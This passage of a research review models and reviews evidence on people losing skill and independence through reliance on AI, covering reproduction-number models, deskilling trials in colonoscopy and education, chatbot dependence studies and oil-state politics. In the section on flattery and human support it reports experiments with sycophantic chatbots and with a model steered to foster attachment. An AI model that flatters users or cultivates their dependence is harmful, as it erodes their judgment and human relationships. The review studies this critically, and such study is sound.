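The average number of converts is T(r/2)[1 + w(s̄ − B)]. Dividing this by the line above gives the reproduction number of return:

[1 + w(s̄ − B)] / [1 + w(B − s̄)].

The reproduction number for independent work exceeds one exactly when s̄ exceeds B. Independent work therefore spreads if the people who try it are, on average over the time they keep trying, better at the task than AI-assisted workers. The people they convert also start with no skill, so the same reproduction number applies to each generation.

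When earnings hardly affect copying, people go back at the constant rate r/2 whatever their skill. Their average skill is then λ/(λ + r/2). With ρ = 2λ/r, the threshold for return is

B < ρ/(1 + ρ).

Setting λ to 0.2r gives a ρ of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.29. With w at 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.32 because the least skilled give up first and those who persist make a better impression. Lambiotte tested this by placing 20 unskilled independent workers among 10,000 AI users. The chance that they brought AI use below half fell to zero as B rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

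The same count for one AI user among experts gives [1 + w(B − 1)]/[1 + w(1 − B)], which exceeds one when B exceeds 1. With w at 0.8 and ρ at 0.4, the two formulas give:

| Benefit of AI, B | Reproduction number of AI use among experts | Reproduction number of return among AI users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 1.17 | 0.16 |

When the benefit is between 0.32 and 1, both numbers are below one. A researcher who measured only the first number, at a benefit of 0.6, would conclude that reliance on AI can't sustain itself. That is correct while nearly everyone works alone but wrong once nearly everyone relies on AI. Wang's backward bifurcation leads to the same error, but the harm there comes from losing other people's support. In these simulations, each person's own loss of skill is enough.

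The trap depends heavily on impatience. At a benefit of 0.6, someone who stopped using AI and didn't go back would overtake the AI users after about 4.6 time units (a time unit is the average interval between decisions) and make up the lost earnings after about 11. But people in the model give up after 1.6 on average, because they compare current earnings and don't consider what they could earn after practising. A population that planned ahead, or an employer willing to accept worse work for a few months, could escape the trap at benefits where the model predicts that nobody will. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions among the extensions still to be made.

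### Why relearning and erosion matter at different times

So far, the rates of skill loss and relearning have been equal. When Lambiotte separates them, the threshold for return depends only on the relearning rate, because a person who gives up AI after everyone's skill has gone starts from zero, however quickly it was lost. Doubling the relearning rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per time unit raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so people can return even when AI is considerably more useful. Changing the rate of skill loss from 0.1 to 0.4 made no visible difference to the simulated returns.

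Erosion matters earlier, while many people still work alone. Some of them have recently come back from using AI. If skills erode quickly, these people are worse at the task, and independent work looks less attractive to anyone watching. At a benefit of 0.6, the tipping point is at 71 per cent adoption when the erosion rate is 0.1, 59 per cent when it is 0.2 and 48 per cent when it is 0.4. (These figures assume that skills have had time to adjust to people's behaviour.)

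This affects how researchers should measure ρ. Frigerio and colleagues propose estimating it from the half-life of an unpractised skill and from how long people keep to one way of working:

ρ = 0.69 × persistence / half-life.

With a persistence of 12 weeks and a half-life of eight weeks, for instance, ρ is about 1, and the threshold for return under the simple formula is near 0.5. But the half-life measures forgetting, and the model assumes that relearning is equally fast. If relearning took twice as long, the ρ that matters for return would be about 0.5 and the threshold about a third. A study that measured only how fast people lose a skill would therefore miss how fast they relearn it, which the threshold for return depends on.

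### Who holds the skill

Two populations can have the same share of AI users and the same average skill, yet end up in opposite states. Take 1,000 people, of whom 700 use AI, with a benefit of 0.6 and ρ at 0.4. In each population 600 people are fully skilled and 400 have no skill:

| | Skilled people among the 300 who work alone | Skilled people among the 700 AI users | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
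| First population | 300 | 300 | Everybody works alone |
| Second population | 120 | 480 | Everybody uses AI |

The outcomes follow from a boundary that Lambiotte fitted to simulations of 5,000 people. Only people who work independently produce results that show others what independent work can do, so experts do nothing for its reputation while they use AI. They can help later if they return to independent work before losing their skill. Lambiotte estimates that a unit of skill influences the outcome about three times as much when its holder works independently.

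Across 8,820 simulated runs with 70 per cent initial adoption, the average skill at the start predicted the outcome correctly 86 per cent of the time. Equations that tracked the average skill of each group, together with the spread of skill among people working alone, were right 97 per cent of the time. The spread matters because unskilled people are the first to take up AI, which raises the average skill of the people still working alone.

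In the three-domain illustration, the starting mix of losses soon stopped mattering. Here it can determine the final state, so knowing a population's AI use and average test scores would not be enough to tell which way it was heading. Researchers would also have to test AI users and non-users separately.

### A temporary advantage

To study temporary changes, Lambiotte has people make 2 per cent of their decisions at random. This adds a few AI users to a population of experts and a few independent workers to a population of AI users, much as outside pressure adds new losses. Both states become easier to leave, and the range of benefits in which both are stable shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

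Lambiotte then raised the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might, before returning it to 0.6. In 20 simulations of each duration, no population stayed with AI after a boost of 15 time units, 30 per cent did after 16, and all did after 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 16 units is roughly four months.

Part of this time is needed for AI to spread from the few who already use it, so the critical duration rises to about 24 units when only 0.5 per cent of decisions are random. The rest depends on how fast skills erode. The boost has to last about 37 units when the erosion rate is 0.05 instead of 0.2, and only 11 when it is 0.8. The boost in these simulations is very large, since it doubles the benefit and makes AI better than an expert. An increase that stayed below 0.82 would leave the low-adoption state stable and shouldn't lock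 anyone in.

The observed jump points also depend on how fast AI changes. When the benefit rises from 0.1 to 1.2 over about 70 years of weekly decisions and later falls equally slowly, adoption rises above one half at a benefit of 0.86 and falls below it at 0.45. When each change takes two years, the figures are 1.11 and 0.19. If AI had been improving quickly, a government that inferred the threshold from the benefit at which adoption took off would overestimate it.

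### The enrichment paradox model

*The enrichment paradox* follows only two quantities, average human capability H and the share D of tasks that people delegate:

H′ = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D′ = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

In the simulation, people learn faster if they already have some skill and do more of the work themselves, and they forget in proportion to what they delegate. Delegation grows when AI capability K exceeds human capability, and further when others delegate. A small constant, 0.01, allows people with no skill to start learning again.

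Full dependence is stable in this model at every level of AI capability, whereas in Lambiotte's model people abandon AI if its benefit is small enough. The results differ mainly because this model gives everyone the average skill, so nobody can become more skilled than the others and show the benefit of working independently. Lambiotte's threshold for return also falls to zero when people switch so often that everyone's skill is nearly the same.

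The critical value of about 0.85 for K comes from simulations of 100 people. In the equations, full autonomy remains stable for every K below one. *The enrichment paradox* attributes the difference to random fluctuations that push people past the tipping point, but their starting position would be enough to explain it. With the baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and a K of 0.85, the tipping point is at a capability of 0.94 with 9 per cent of tasks delegated. This calculation leaves out a factor for the range of tasks AI can do. The simulated people start at a capability of about 0.8 with 10 per cent delegated, so they are already past the tipping point. A population that starts with more skill might stay autonomous at a higher K.

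The claim that dependence is practically irreversible is also weaker than it looks. According to the supplement, recovery from zero to half of full capability takes about 2,000 time units with AI removed, but solving the equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. That is still four times as long as it takes to lose half of one's skill under full delegation.

The paper estimates the forgetting rate β separately in education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation. Each estimate uses one observed decline and the time it took, so the model necessarily matches each field. For aviation, the paper treats a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill. A broader test uses 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. With three shared parameters, the model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation. But the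 researchers supplied each country's internet use as the measure of delegation, so they tested the equation for learning and forgetting, not the equation for delegation that produces the tipping point. The paper calls the critical value a hypothesis.

Compulsory practice helps somewhat in the simulations. At a K of 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of tasks without AI raises capability by 92 per cent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. To raise it above one half, people must work without AI two days in five.

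### A model of one person's abilities

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, leave out copying and model one person. X is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and Y is accumulated knowledge. Both are on a scale like that of IQ tests, where 100 is average, and time is in years:

X′ = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

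Y′ = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X.

Without AI, X and Y settle at about 88 and 105. AI changes the four coefficients that multiply X and Y. Each change equals a chosen maximum times R⁴/(1 + R⁴), where R is AI capability relative to the person's. Benchmark scores for a frontier model gave an R of 0.54, at which AI has 8 per cent of its maximum effect. This percentage depends on how the researchers classify AI's memory, and leaving memory out raises it to 21 per cent.

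If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge, the normal state can disappear abruptly. Within the range studied, this happens only if the maximum weakening is at least 1.23 times the original contribution, so that very capable AI would make the contribution negative. Another combination of effects makes reasoning and knowledge rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle, but reasoning then varies between 9 and 43 on a scale with an average of 100, so we can learn little from it about real people.

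Jolakoski and colleagues chose the human coefficients to give a plausible pattern of ageing, in which reasoning falls from 100 to 88 between the ages of 20 and 60 and knowledge rises from 100 to 105. They varied the effects of AI freely rather than fitting them to data. The model has no reproduction number, since one person's decline does not affect anyone else, but it shows that a threshold can arise without social influence.

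### If AI complements skill or the payoffs change

All the earlier results in which people copy one another assume that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. Lambiotte relaxes this assumption by adding q times the user's skill to the payoff of AI. Hysteresis almost vanishes when q is large enough. With some crowding and random switching, the range of benefits in which both states are stable has a width of 0.24 when q is 0, 0.14 when q is 0.2, and 0.05 when q is 0.4.

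This narrowing is less reassuring than it sounds, because it happens when experts switch to AI sooner, and their skill then erodes as before. The reproduction number of return doesn't change, because long-term users have no skill left for AI to complement. But an expert who takes up AI now earns more at first, which attracts other experts. When copying is nearly random and there is no crowding, applying the count used for return to adoption gives a threshold of 1 − q/(1 + ρ). With q and ρ both at 0.4, adoption spreads above a benefit of 0.71 instead of 1, while return still requires a benefit below 0.29.

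In the example from Frigerio and colleagues with ρ at 1, the trap disappears if tools preserve at least 47 per cent of full skill in people who rely on AI. In the model of Jolakoski and colleagues, AI can raise both knowledge and reasoning. Suppose it weakens the upkeep of reasoning by a proportion n and strengthens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by a proportion p. Both abilities decline if p is smaller than n, and both improve if p is more than 1.89 times n. In between, knowledge improves while reasoning declines. The factor of 1.89 is the inverse of the loop gain of 0.53 between the two abilities. Extra knowledge helps reasoning only through this loop.

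Stronger crowding can also remove the trap. When copying is nearly random, crowding raises the threshold for return from ρ/(1 + ρ) to c + ρ/(1 + ρ). If the new threshold exceeds 1, some people use AI and others don't. With c at 0.25 and ρ at 1, the threshold is 0.75, close to the 0.79 that Frigerio and colleagues found with some random switching. Making AI output more varied weakens crowding, which benefits AI users in the short run but makes widespread reliance harder to undo. In one of their examples, it lowers the point of return from 0.79 to 0.65 but barely moves the point of adoption, from 0.96 to 0.95.

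How the crowding penalty grows with AI use affects where a population ends up. If the penalty stays small until many people use AI and then grows steeply, the two stable states can be almost no use and partial use. If it rises quickly and then levels off, the stable states can be partial use and nearly complete use. Both kinds of hysteresis can occur even where a penalty proportional to use would prevent it.

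Changing how people copy one another has less effect. When Lambiotte's simulated people copy only those who earn more, the range in which both states are stable narrows from 0.24 to 0.20. A core of highly skilled people then keeps working without AI, because anyone who earns more than the AI users does not copy them.

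## Experiments on how people lose and regain independence

Models of reliance on AI need at least four rates: how fast people take up AI because others use it, how fast users become dependent, how fast unused skills fade, and how fast people recover. Experiments have measured something close to dependence and skill loss over periods of ten minutes to four weeks. Hardly anyone has studied recovery, and there seem to be no randomised trials of peer influence on AI use.

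### Skill after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. About half could ask an AI assistant, GPT-5, for help with the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The other two experiments had the same structure but added a short pretest without AI.

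| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first row is probably too large. The analysis included only people who solved at least three of the first 12 problems, which the assistant could do for them. The researchers excluded 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more people who struggled with fractions remained in the AI group. The pretest fixed this in the second experiment, where the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

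Extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people who had got used to instant solutions may have stopped trying. Their motivation might return by the next morning, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

The control group had also just practised on up to 12 problems without help. In the models, skills erode slowly from disuse. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research implying that unused cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months. At a half-life of eight weeks, a skill would decline by about 0.01 per cent in ten minutes without practice, so the experiments can't have measured this erosion. Missed practice and lower effort are much more likely to explain the results.

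How well people later worked alone seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, and those who reported not using it solved 89 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who didn't use it did better than the control group, which had no assistant. Part of the difference therefore probably reflects existing differences between the participants, even though their pretest scores were similar.

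Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. I think three problems at the end of a fifteen-minute session are too little evidence for that. They suggest that the effect might build up because each time people hand over a task, working alone feels slower and harder by comparison, which makes them more likely to hand over the next one. An experiment would have to follow people for much longer to test this.

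### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect on test scores. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI, and then tested them without it. Students with access to AI scored higher. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed learning more. A week later, their advantage was smaller but still present. It lasted among those who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

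The students in that experiment were learning something new, so even those whose advantage faded had not lost a skill they already had. The result is evidence about how fast people learn and forget with AI. It also shows that an immediate test can mislead, because the gains lasted longer with one kind of use than with the other.

Trials in schools and universities have also had mixed results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 junior secondary school students in Sierra Leone. In classes assigned to Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, teachers used it in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Mathematics results rose by 0.26 standard deviations, averaged over all students in those classes, whether or not they used it. Liu and colleagues cite two randomised trials that found harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails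 can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues report that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui found that undergraduates performed worse after coursework with AI, and that the effect lasted.

The trials differed in both their students and the kind of help the AI gave, so we can't tell which difference reversed the effect. But the results don't fit well with a model in which every hour of AI use erodes skill at a fixed rate. Frigerio and colleagues describe another experiment that suggests why. AI explanations helped people learn when they still had to make the decision themselves, while AI recommendations improved their immediate decisions without a comparable gain in learning.

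### Doctors who work with AI every day

Evidence from hospitals covers longer periods and people who already have the skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced colonoscopy doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible polyps. Their main measure was the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share for examinations done without AI fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

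This study is observational. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* adds that once the centres had AI, examinations were randomly assigned to use it or not, so doctors couldn't keep the easier or harder patients for AI. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who kept working without AI, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall. The review's search found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study. Scientific American was too confident when it said in 2026 that relying on AI tools degrades physicians' abilities.

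*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
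|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

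The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. By the standard formula, researchers need nearly 1,400 examinations per phase for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent. The experienced group had fewer than 1,100 in each phase, and the inexperienced group fewer than 700. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a lasting fall of about five percentage points.

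The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. But they never measured unaided performance during the AI phase, so we don't know whether their doctors' skills had declined at all. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

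### From use to dependence

Emotional dependence is easier to study over a few weeks, because researchers can ask people about it repeatedly. The largest trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it acted warmer and more eager for a relationship with some people, and colder and more formal with others.

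At first, people found the warmer versions much more engaging, but by the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk by 62 per cent. Their attachment didn't shrink, and on a scale of 0 to 100, users of the warmer versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A month of conversations with the warmer versions brought no measurable benefit to users' emotional or social health.

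Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of all participants and liking fell for 41 per cent, so 28 per cent would have shown both changes by chance if the two were independent. The trial found fewer than that, which makes the 23 per cent figure less alarming than it sounds.

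The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warmer version instead of politics with a colder one, about one more person did. These are the closest available figures to a rate of moving from use to dependence, although wanting a chatbot more after four weeks is much milder than being unable to manage without it.

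Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores.

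But participants chose how long to talk, from one minute a day to nearly 28. Growing dependence may have made them talk longer, or other problems in their lives may have caused both. The trial did randomly assign people to text or voice, and at equal amounts of use, those with voice were slightly less dependent than those with text. This comparison is incomplete, because voice also led people to talk for longer. The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show how much dependence the chatbot caused overall.

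### Flattery and human support

If reliance on AI weakens relationships, as Wang's model assumes, people who want to stop relying on it have fewer people to turn to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in five studies, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Afterwards, those who used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than those who used the neutral one. They were also more inclined to feel they had talked about the problem enough.

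The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. They each had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, except for one group that had none. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask the people closest to them. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot.

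That is a small difference, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Time with others matters for a reproduction number because friends and relatives would lose support if chatbot users withdrew from them. A friend might still notice that conversations had become shallower, but Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed only the users.

Wang's trap also depends on people with little human support taking up AI faster and staying dependent for longer. The evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had a larger effect on the study's main outcomes for people with weaker social networks. Fang and colleagues found that people who already socialised little socialised even less after personal conversations with the chatbot. Neither study measured how long isolated people stay dependent.

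### How long the effects last

A recovery rate needs at least two measurements after people stop using AI. If a loss has size L₁ at one time and L₂ at a later time t, and people recover a constant share of it per unit of time, the rate is

g = ln(L₁/L₂)/t.

If doctors' adenoma detection rate were six percentage points lower when they gave up AI and still three points lower a month later, g would be 0.69 a month and a loss would last about six weeks on average. None of these studies reports both the initial drop and the later one.

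| Study | Rate it bears on | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Skill loss | Immediately after losing AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learning and forgetting | One week later |
| Google and Fab AI | Learning | End of the trial |
| Budzyń and colleagues (observational) | Skill loss | While doctors still used AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Skill loss and recovery | Some months after losing AI |
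| Kirk and colleagues | Dependence | End of four weeks of use |
| Fang and colleagues | Dependence | End of four weeks of use |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Loss of human support | End of three weeks of use |

Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 other people talk to a chatbot once and questioned them a month later. Whether the chatbot had been warm or cold made no difference to how much they wanted AI companionship in future. One conversation may have no such effect, or the effect may have worn off. We would need the same measurement soon after the conversation to know which.

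The data of Fang and colleagues are weak evidence that people recover from dependence. If two people's dependence scores were one point apart after the first week, the higher scorer was on average only 0.76 points ahead at the end of the fourth. But the gap could have narrowed because some people score high on a questionnaire by chance and score closer to average the next time, as Fang and colleagues note. All the participants were also still using the chatbot.

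Jolakoski and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues that came closer to the right design. It followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months, and 18 of them returned for another session in which they switched between writing with and without AI. People who wrote with AI recalled less of their own essays immediately afterwards. A study of recovery needs to switch people back like this, but 18 people in one session are too few to estimate a rate.

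The best available starting point is probably to combine the two colonoscopy designs. Doctors would perform some examinations without AI while still using it in others, as in Poland, and researchers would keep testing them after AI was withdrawn, as in Norway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the three-point loss in the example, researchers would need about 3,400 examinations before AI was introduced and 3,400 at the later date, compared with 795 and 648 in the Polish study.

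### Taking up AI because others use it

In the epidemic models, AI use spreads by contact, and in practice it has spread quickly. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at a selective US college and found that over 80 per cent had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Students who thought it helped them learn were much more likely to use it.

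Rapid adoption isn't evidence of peer influence, however. Suppose nobody stops using AI after starting. If 1 per cent of students use it at first and everybody else picks it up from a fellow student, a transmission rate of about 3 a year brings use to 80 per cent after two years. But if each non-user starts independently at a rate of 0.8 a year, perhaps after reading the news, use also reaches 80 per cent after two years, with no transmission. The curves have different shapes in between, but new models and changes in college rules could easily blur the difference.

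Friends also resemble one another. Two computer science students may both use AI because it suits their course, even if neither has influenced the other. To separate influence from resemblance, researchers have to choose people at random, change their behaviour, and see whether their friends' behaviour changes too.

In *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design* (2011), Aral and Walker randomly assigned versions of a Facebook application to 9,687 users, who had 1.4 million friends. One version automatically notified friends of the user's activity, another also let the user send personal invitations, and a control version had neither feature. Because assignment was random, the friends of users in each group should have been alike on average. Automatic notifications increased the application's spread to friends by 246 per cent, and personal invitations added a further 98 per cent.

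An equivalent trial for AI would give some people access at random, then record whether their colleagues or classmates took it up. Researchers would need to know who is connected to whom before the trial started, and to account for people with friends in both groups, who would blur the comparison. The trial in Sierra Leone assigned 24 groups of students to AI and 24 to ordinary teaching, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Its result therefore includes any influence of students on their classmates, but doesn't separate it from the effect of using AI oneself. If some classes had given access to a quarter of their students and others to three-quarters, researchers could have compared the students without access in each to measure how much their classmates' use affected them.

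### From an individual effect to a reproduction number

Medical researchers sometimes infect volunteers deliberately and keep them in isolation. They can measure how ill the volunteers get and how long they stay infectious, but not how many people each would have infected at home. Most experiments on AI use have the same limitation. The researchers supply the AI, so any loss of skill comes from outside pressure, and the participants usually work alone. Even a large effect is therefore no evidence about b, the rate at which one loss causes others.

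The self-reinforcing habit that Liu and colleagues suggest wouldn't change this. If handing over one task makes a person more likely to hand over the next, that person's loss lasts longer, which lowers g. Other people's skills don't change unless the habit affects them too.

A trial of peer influence would supply the missing part, but it would still have to measure duration. In an invented example, an employer gives AI to some staff at random, and each of them has five colleagues outside the trial. After a year, 30 per cent of these colleagues use AI, compared with 20 per cent of the colleagues of staff who didn't get it. Each user has therefore caused 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 extra users in a year. If people use AI for a year on average and keep the same influence throughout, the reproduction number is 0.5. If they use it for three years, it is 1.5. (Both figures are too high if some of the extra users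 would have started a little later anyway.)

Even this would be a reproduction number for AI use rather than for lost independence. A skilled programmer who recommends an AI tool spreads its use without having lost anything. Losses reproduce only if one person's loss leads to losses in others, as could happen when a senior doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided has to train a junior one. To test this, researchers would have to compare trainees whose teachers use AI equally but have kept different amounts of unaided skill.

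## Data on institutions, and the problem of telling reproduction from a common cause

The three-domain illustration needs nine numbers, all of them guesses so far. Historical data are relevant to several. Researchers have measured what happened when governments relied on oil revenue instead of taxes on wages, when towns lacked good local newspapers, and when legislatures weakened unions, but seldom in a form that fits the matrix.

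### States that live on oil

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It measured oil dependence by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and democracy on a scale of 0 to 10. After adjusting for income, religion and each country's earlier level of democracy, Ross found that a one-standard-deviation rise in oil dependence was associated with a 0.49-point fall in democracy over five years. For a state as dependent as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s, the estimated effect was a fall of 1.5 points.

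This means each percentage point of GDP in fuel exports lowers democracy by about 0.35 points on a 100-point scale. If AI profits that replaced wages had the same effect, and economic leverage fell by one point for each percentage point of GDP that shifted from wages to AI profits, the matrix entry for the effect of economic loss on politics would be about 0.35. If today's wage share, a little over half of GDP, counted as 100 points of leverage instead, the entry would be about 0.18. Both conversions are very rough.

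The estimate may also be wrong. Ross notes that the effect of oil is no longer statistically significant in a model with fixed effects, which compares each country only with itself at other times. This is the main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011). A badly run state may export little except oil because no other industry has grown there, and bad government may also be why it isn't democratic. Haber and Menaldo used data going back as far as 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

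Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data with fixed effects and found that oil did strongly inhibit democracy, but only after about 1980. Most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effect, since as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the producers.

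Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments of oil-rich developing countries took over assets and profits that a handful of foreign companies had controlled. If they are right, very profitable AI companies wouldn't by themselves free a government from depending on its citizens. The government would also have to collect a large part of the profits. A tax on AI, which many people propose as a remedy for lost wages, could therefore reduce citizens' economic losses but also weaken their political influence.

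It is doubtful how far any of this applies to rich democracies. The dispute is mostly about whether autocracies with oil stay autocratic, and much less about whether democracies with oil decline. Ross's model also predicts much smaller effects in richer countries. If a country of 20 million people discovered oil worth $10 billion a year, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points at an income of $800 a head but only 0.16 at $8,000. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier studies and found an overall negative association between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions and institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, write that researchers still disagree about whether the effect exists.

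The disempowerment thesis depends on governments having less reason to listen to people they don't need to tax. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue raised from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. Taxation as Ross measured it therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

Experimental results on the mechanism also conflict. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a campaign that collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large Congolese city. Compliance rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent, and political participation, such as going to town hall meetings, rose by about five percentage points, or 31 per cent. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* reports experiments in Ghana and Uganda in which people cared as much about how the government used oil and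 aid money as about how it used taxes. One suggested reason is that people feel they own all public revenue. Another is that value-added tax is hard to notice, whereas residents would have noticed the Congolese campaign because it was the first time most of them had been asked to pay a formal tax. If citizens came to see AI revenue as theirs, the loss of income tax might matter less than the thesis assumes.

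### Whose preferences become policy

People can also lose political leverage while elections remain free, if policy follows the preferences of the rich. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. After controlling for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, they found almost no association between the preferences of middle-income people and government policy.

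Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the same proposals. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of the 185 where they disagreed. If each group had an even chance of getting its way, the result would fall between 43 and 57 per cent in 19 samples out of 20, so 53 per cent is weak evidence that the rich have an advantage.

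The two findings are compatible, because people on middle incomes often get what they want when the rich want it too. This influence would be fragile if AI made the owners of capital much richer and their interests diverged from everyone else's. But both studies describe how unequal influence was over two decades. To fill in the matrix, we need to know how much people's influence changes after they lose economic leverage, and neither study followed people through such a loss.

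### Media, votes and representation

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) measured the effect of media on votes more directly in *The Fox News Effect*. By 2000, cable companies had introduced the conservative channel Fox News in only about a fifth of US towns. The Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar ones without the channel.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 35,000 users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The effects on turnout and polarisation were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Because the deactivation was short, and the users' friends and politicians were still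 on the platforms, the experiment couldn't show how politics would differ if social media had never existed.

Changing how people vote doesn't necessarily reduce their leverage, however. Someone who changes parties after watching television still has a vote, and the government may still respond to it. Snyder and Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010) is closer to the kind of data the matrix requires. Some US newspapers sell mainly within one congressional district, while others have readers in several and so write less about each representative. Where coverage was thin for this reason, people knew less about their representatives, who in turn did less for their districts. They testified less often at hearings and voted more often with their party, and their districts received less federal money.

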